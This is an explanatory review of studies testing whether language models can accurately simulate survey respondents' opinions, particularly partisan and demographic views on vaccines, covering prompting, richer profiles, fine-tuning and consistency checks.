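Huang and Lee tested fairly cheap models with little or no reasoning enabled. They used newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, to help revise their manuscript but did not test them. Reasoning could affect the results. In a pilot with 50 respondents, Gemini's kappa on vaccine safety was 0.47 under its default settings and 0.19 with its reasoning budget set to zero, the setting used in the main experiment. However, the two pilot runs were almost five months apart, so the model may have changed between them.

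### COVID-19 vaccination intentions

Models also make opposite mistakes when they aren't told a person's party. In *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025) simulated Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine during 2020, before most people could have one. They gave four small, freely available models profiles listing a person's age, gender, income, race, education and level of worry, and a description of the pandemic at one of four points in the year. They then compared the models' answers with those from a large panel survey.

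In the survey, about a quarter of people were unwilling to get vaccinated at the start of the pandemic. That share rose to more than 40% between July and September, then fell to just under 40% in the last three months of the year. Llama 3 was close at first but later overstated people's willingness. Galactica overstated their reluctance throughout. Ministral also overstated reluctance until September, then came closest of the four models. Gemma 2 was about right only from July to September.

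The simplest version of the consensus explanation doesn't easily account for Galactica's errors. Much of its training text was scientific, yet it predicted too much reluctance to be vaccinated. Khaokaew and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that scientific writing may have taught it to emphasise risk and uncertainty, which would have been reasonable in early 2020, when no vaccine had finished its trials. The question was also about intentions, and someone can accept the science on vaccines in general while preferring to wait before taking a new one.

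The profiles didn't include party, so the study can't show whether the models were less accurate for Republicans. Most of the models made racial groups too alike, while Gemma and Ministral produced very wide differences by education. Gemma's lowest rate for any education group was 6% of its highest, which Khaokaew and colleagues consider inconsistent with real behaviour. The same model can evidently understate differences by race and exaggerate differences by education.

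The paper defines vaccine "acceptance" as the share of respondents who said they would not get vaccinated, the reverse of the usual meaning. Its statement that acceptance was highest among Black respondents therefore appears to mean that they were the least willing to get vaccinated.

### Belief in false claims about vaccines

The consensus explanation applies most directly to people who believe false claims. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models could simulate such people. One of its three surveys, from 2023, asked 486 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how accurate each of five false health claims was and how willing they would be to share it. Some of the claims were about vaccines, including one that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

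The profiles were much more detailed than Huang and Lee's, with demographics, political leaning, trust in science, use of news and social media, and information about the people each respondent talked to. Choi and colleagues then had a range of models answer as each respondent.

The simulated answers broadly followed the distribution of the real ones and were usually moderately correlated with them, although this varied by model, prompt and survey. The correlations show that at least some models portrayed some people as believing false claims more than others. A model that never expressed false beliefs would give everyone the same low rating, so its answers couldn't correlate with those of individual people, though they might still match the distribution fairly well if most real people rejected the claims.

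The simulated answers were too predictable. In the real health survey, believing a claim and being willing to share it had a correlation of 0.61, and the correlation was stronger in the simulated answers. Across the three surveys, the facts in the profiles explained only 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but much more of the variation in the simulated ones. The simulated answers depended too heavily on attitudes and habits and hardly at all on whom people talked to.

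This resembles Bang and colleagues' finding that simulated people held the views associated with their party label far more consistently than real people do. Choi and colleagues also examined the training text of an openly published model and the explanations that models generated for their answers. They suspect that the models learned these overly neat relationships from how people write about misinformation. People who distrust scientists often appear in articles about false vaccine claims, so a model may portray everyone with that attitude as believing the claims. But political leaning was only one of the attitudes in the profiles, so the results don't show that the models relied too much on party in particular.

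## Whether better prompts, richer profiles or further training close the gap

Researchers who want to reduce these errors disagree about their cause. Some think models lack information about what conservatives believe, especially conservatives who depart from the party line. Others think models have this information but fail to use it when prompted to answer as a particular person. Each attempted remedy tests one of these explanations. Changing the form of a model's answer adds no information, so if that alone improves accuracy, the model must already have had the information it needed. If a model improves only after it is given real survey answers, it probably lacked some of that information.

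A prompt can also contain too little information. Age, sex and party alone aren't enough to identify which Republicans distrust the measles vaccine, however much data about Republicans a model was trained on.

### Describing a group instead of playing its members

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of using a model to estimate a group's opinions. First, they read off the probability the model gave each lettered answer, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. Second, they had the model write 30 simulated answers from the group. Third, they had it state what percentage of the group would choose each option. The questions came from Pew polls, international surveys of values, and a new survey about which books people would like to read.

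They scored the results by total variation, which is the share of a group's answers that would have to change for the prediction to match:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |\text{predicted}_k - \text{real}_k|$$

In Pew's 2025 poll, 52% of Republicans supported the school MMR requirement. Suppose the other 48% opposed it. A model that answers "support" every time it plays a Republican has a total variation distance of 0.48 from the poll result, even though it gives the most common answer. A model that estimates 60% support has a distance of 0.08. A percentage can show disagreement within the group, which a single role-played answer can't.

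| Model | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

The answer probabilities were less accurate than assuming that every option was equally popular, which would have scored 0.363. The 30 written answers were better, but not as good as the stated percentages. Part of that difference comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 random draws from the real distribution would have scored 0.115.

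A simpler experiment shows that the problem can't be only a lack of knowledge. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin landed heads and asked it to simulate a flip, but the probabilities it gave to heads and tails were badly wrong. It did much better when it stated the probability or wrote out 30 flips. Studies that rely on answer probabilities, including Santurkar and colleagues' steering tests, have therefore probably underestimated what models know about each group.

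*BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same pattern in most newer general-purpose models. The exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour, which tended to simulate people better than they described them. One, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating and last at describing. This suggests that training can teach a model to role-play a population well without improving the model's stated estimates.

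Better descriptions don't necessarily close the accuracy gap. Meister and colleagues' scores are averages over several groups, which can hide differences between them, and GPT-4o mini was still less accurate for conservatives when Gong and colleagues asked it for whole distributions. GPT-4 beat human guessers on the Pew and book questions, scoring 0.204 to their 0.250 (lower is better). Meister and colleagues find this unimpressive because people are known to misjudge what the other party thinks.

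A description also gives no information about individuals. A researcher could draw simulated people at random from the stated percentages, but their opinions wouldn't be correlated the way real people's are. When Bang and colleagues tried this with real party percentages and no language model, opinions on unrelated issues were only about half as correlated as in the real survey.

Models also seem to lack some knowledge. When Meister and colleagues gave them a group's real answers to five similar questions, every model except GPT-3.5 improved. The examples also reduced stereotyping. Without the examples, models playing Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats. The examples made this difference much smaller.

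### Interviews and survey answers as profiles

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of richer profiles, and the researchers have since redone it with Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for roughly two hours about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey and other questionnaires, and again two weeks later.

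Claude predicted each person's survey answers from different kinds of profile. The researchers withheld the answer it had to predict and removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between the ideological groups Claude predicted best and worst.

| Information about each person | Accuracy | Gap by ideology (points) |
|---|---|---|
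| Demographics | 60.4% | 7.9 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 6.9 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 5.2 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 5.2 |

Guessing the most common answer for everybody would have been right 59.3% of the time. Using demographic profiles eliminated only 3% of the errors left by that method, while using interview and survey answers together eliminated 33%. Demographic simulations agreed more often with a simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the person they were meant to represent (61%).

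Giving Claude people's survey answers narrowed the gap in how well it predicted people of different ideologies. The interview alone also appeared to narrow the gap, but that improvement could have been due to chance. Survey answers may help more because they show directly where a conservative departs from the usual conservative position, which often has to be inferred from a life story. With both sources, the remaining gap was no larger than the gap in how consistently people of different ideologies answered the same questions twice, so some of it may reflect less stable answers. The measure is based on ideology instead of party, and it doesn't show which side Claude predicted less well.

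Park and colleagues also looked for a political lean on 92 questions related to ideology. The demographic simulations were only 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than the real answers, which is evidence against a general lean being the main problem in this model. However, exaggerations of both sides would cancel out on this test, and there were clear signs of exaggeration. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 in the demographic simulations, compared with 0.26 among the participants. It fell to 0.38 in simulations based on both the interview and the survey answers.

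Shorter interviews may be nearly as useful. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But this is still a lot of information to collect, and participants received $60 for the interview and first round of questionnaires. The method helps a researcher who can interview the people being simulated, but not someone who only wants to know what Republicans think. Several of the researchers have financial stakes in companies that sell or run such simulations.

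### Related beliefs and departures from the party line

Giving a model a single well-chosen opinion may provide some of the benefit of a long interview. In *Beyond Demographics*, Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024) used a survey to map how opinions on 64 topics are related, and found nine clusters. They then gave simulated people an opinion on one topic and compared the simulated people's other opinions with those of real people.

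Demographics alone did not make the simulated opinions match real ones. Adding one belief greatly improved answers on related topics but not on unrelated ones. If vaccine opinions work the same way, knowing that a Republican gets a flu shot every year should help a model predict that person's view of the measles vaccine, but not of gun control. The improvement on related topics doesn't by itself show that models become more accurate about conservatives in particular.

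Bang and colleagues' method adds made-up differences between people when researchers know only their demographics and politics. Each simulated person gets a random level of interest in politics and random priorities among six values, such as tradition and security. Most also depart from some of their party's usual positions. A Republican's profile might describe their views on climate policy as "somewhat more liberal" than those of most people who share their politics. Simulated people with less interest in politics depart from the party line more often, as political scientists have found among real voters.

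The researchers then adjust the answers to match the real percentages for Democrats, Republicans and independents. They also make each simulated person answer more consistently, because a model that answers at random can look less stereotyped without representing anybody better. On one survey, once the answers were about as consistent as people's, ordinary profiles run on the open model Qwen3.8-27B gave correlations between unrelated issues 1.66 times as strong as the real ones. The new method reduced this ratio to 1.10.

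The results were weaker for GPT-6.1-Sol. After the answers were adjusted to match each party's real percentages, the new method had a larger error in correlations than simply telling the model that people often hold mixed views. When told that someone was more liberal on climate, for example, GPT tended to make that person's answers more liberal on every climate question.

The method can't show whether models would become more accurate about Republicans, because the adjustment supplies the correct percentages for each party. Those percentages are the main thing most people want from a poll, so the method is more useful for studying how opinions combine than for finding out how many conservatives support a policy. None of the three surveys included vaccine questions.

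### Training on survey answers

Prompts and profiles leave the model itself unchanged. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, instead trained models on how groups had answered 3,229 Pew questions. For each question and group, they adjusted the model to reduce

$$D = \sum_{k} \text{real}_k \,\ln\frac{\text{real}_k}{\text{predicted}_k}$$

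This measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises a model for treating a common answer as nearly impossible. If a group is split 52 to 48 and the model predicts 99 to 1, the penalty is about 1.52. If it predicts 60 to 40, the penalty is about 0.01. Training a model to minimise this penalty therefore strongly favours predictions that preserve disagreement within a group.

The researchers tested the models on questions from other Pew polls and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for Llama 3 70B, averaged over 22 groups.

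| Method | Other Pew polls | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming all answers are equally common | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without examples | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Prompt with five real examples | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Training on survey answers | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A second sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Even a perfect model couldn't be expected to do better than the second sample of real people. Measured against that limit, training removed about 41% of the avoidable error left by the best prompt on the other Pew polls, and 50% on the General Social Survey. The gains carried over to questions the model hadn't seen in training, including those from a different organisation's survey. Suh and colleagues also found improvements for groups that weren't in the training data.

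The five examples made this model worse, which conflicts with Meister and colleagues' results. The two studies used different models and questions, so adding real poll results to a prompt may help but is not guaranteed to.

Suh and colleagues report similar improvements for groups of different sizes. If training cut the error by the same proportion for both parties, the accuracy gap would shrink but not disappear. For example, a 40% reduction would lower errors of 0.10 for Democrats and 0.15 for Republicans to 0.06 and 0.09. The averages above don't show whether the error fell by the same proportion for both parties.

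Survey training also dates quickly where opinion shifts, as it has on trust in the CDC.

Training can't make up for missing information about individuals either. Park and colleagues trained another open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it would be tested on. The trained model reached 62.2% accuracy with demographics alone and 75.2% with the interviews and survey answers. The untrained model reached 69.0% with the interviews and survey answers. The richer profiles therefore added 13.0 points, about twice the 6.2 points added by training.

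### Training on what each party writes

An older approach was to train a separate model on each side's writing. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, each on tweets by committed partisans of one party. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government*, a later paper, reports that they used 4.7 million tweets per party. Jiang and colleagues then had the two models complete sentences about 30 public figures and social groups, and compared the attitudes in the text with a national survey from April 2020.

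The two models matched the survey much better than several simpler methods did. As expected, each wrote negatively about the other party's politicians. But attitudes to well-known politicians are among the most partisan, so this was an easy test. A model trained on Republican tweets about vaccines might also learn the views of the most vocal sceptics and miss those of the many Republicans who trust the measles vaccine.

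### Whether left and right roles work equally well

Many users tell a model to answer from the left or the right. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) tested how far this moves a model's answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They assigned the role with a label, a list of political positions, or example questions already answered from one side.

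GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano clearly shifted their answers on both kinds of question in all six languages tested. Most other models, including the larger GPT-4.1, shifted less. Labels and lists of positions usually had little effect. Example questions with answers worked better, mainly on economic questions.

These results can't show whether the models moved equally far in both directions. Bianchi and colleagues report the difference between the left-wing and right-wing roles, which combines two separate movements:

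$$L - R = (L - N) + (N - R)$$

Here $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of liberal answers in the left-wing and right-wing roles, and $N$ is the number with no role. Suppose a model gives 70 liberal answers out of 100 with no role, 75 in the left-wing role and 30 in the right-wing one. The difference between the roles is 45, and 40 of that comes from moving right. A model with the same default that gives 95 and 50 also has a difference of 45, but it moves slightly further left than right.

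Studies disagree about whether models are easier to steer towards liberal or conservative views. Törnberg and Schimmel's models moved further for a conservative user, while *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* found steering towards liberal views easier. A model can also move a long way towards conservative views and still represent conservatives badly.

Bianchi and colleagues' prompts described the right-wing position on vaccines as the view that medical decisions should remain personal choices "without government interference". Their example questions contrasted school vaccine mandates with parents having the final decision. A model that followed these prompts perfectly would oppose school requirements, even though about half of Republicans support them.

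The wording of the questions also mattered. When the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. Only Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models behaved as before. The role may have changed how often the other models said yes more than it changed their politics.

### Cheap checks on a simulated sample

Checking a simulated sample normally requires running the survey it was meant to replace. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that need little or no new data. It tests the checks on nine models, which rated how harmful various claims were to particular groups of people, answering as men, as women and as an average person.

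The first check is whether the average opinion lies between the opinions of the groups that make up the population. For two groups,

$$\text{average} = q \times \text{men} + (1-q) \times \text{women}$$

where $q$ is the share of men and must be between 0 and 1. A stricter version requires the same $q$ for every claim, because the proportion of men shouldn't change from one claim to the next. The same arithmetic works for parties. If a model says that 50% of Republicans, 65% of independents and 90% of Democrats support a vaccine requirement, it can't also say that 95% of all adults do.

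The second check is whether the differences between groups fit what is already known. Men and women should agree that a circle is round, and should differ somewhat on claims about abortion. Where the expected difference is less obvious, Neumann and colleagues compare the model with a small survey.

No model passed every test. The average was plausibly in range for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. GPT-5 mini produced a small difference between men and women on the obvious claims and no clear difference on abortion. Training GPT-3.5 on 40 claims rated by people corrected the differences between groups but made its averages less consistent.

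The newer models tended to understate the differences between men and women on divisive topics. By contrast, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents in Pew's tests tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. A correction that improves results on one task could therefore worsen them on another.

A model can pass both checks and still be wrong. If it portrayed Republicans as far too sceptical of vaccines, Democrats about right and the public somewhere in between, its answers would be consistent and would fit the expectation that Republicans are more sceptical. The second check also depends on accurate expectations, and many Democrats greatly misjudge what Republicans think. Neumann and colleagues tested differences between men and women, not between parties, and compared average opinions without checking the spread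 within each group.

### Asking GPT for conservative views of a vaccine policy

A recent poll is the first place to look for how many conservatives support a policy. Deane (2026) says in *How Pew Research Center is* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion. GPT with web access can help find a poll and explain its wording, which is much easier than predicting the result.

For a new proposal with no poll, such as splitting the MMR vaccine into three shots, the evidence favours asking GPT what percentage of Republicans would support it over asking GPT to play a conservative. The question should name the vaccine and the policy, because Republicans' answers vary widely with both. Including real results by party from the most similar existing poll questions may help. The user can also ask for estimates for Democrats, independents and all adults, and check that the figures are consistent.

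A simulated answer will still be a rough guess. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulated sample came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. With an error that large, a simulation could easily be wrong about whether most members of a divided party support a vaccine policy.

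A reader who wants the arguments behind the numbers can reasonably ask a model for the best case that conservatives make on each side of the policy, covering parents' rights and trust in health agencies as well as safety. These studies score survey answers, so they provide little evidence about how good the model's arguments would be. The best available test is to compare those arguments with what conservatives have written, or to show them to a few conservatives who disagree with one another.

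Asking a second model is also worthwhile. GPT and Claude erred in opposite directions on vaccine safety, so a user who asked only one would have had no sign of the error.
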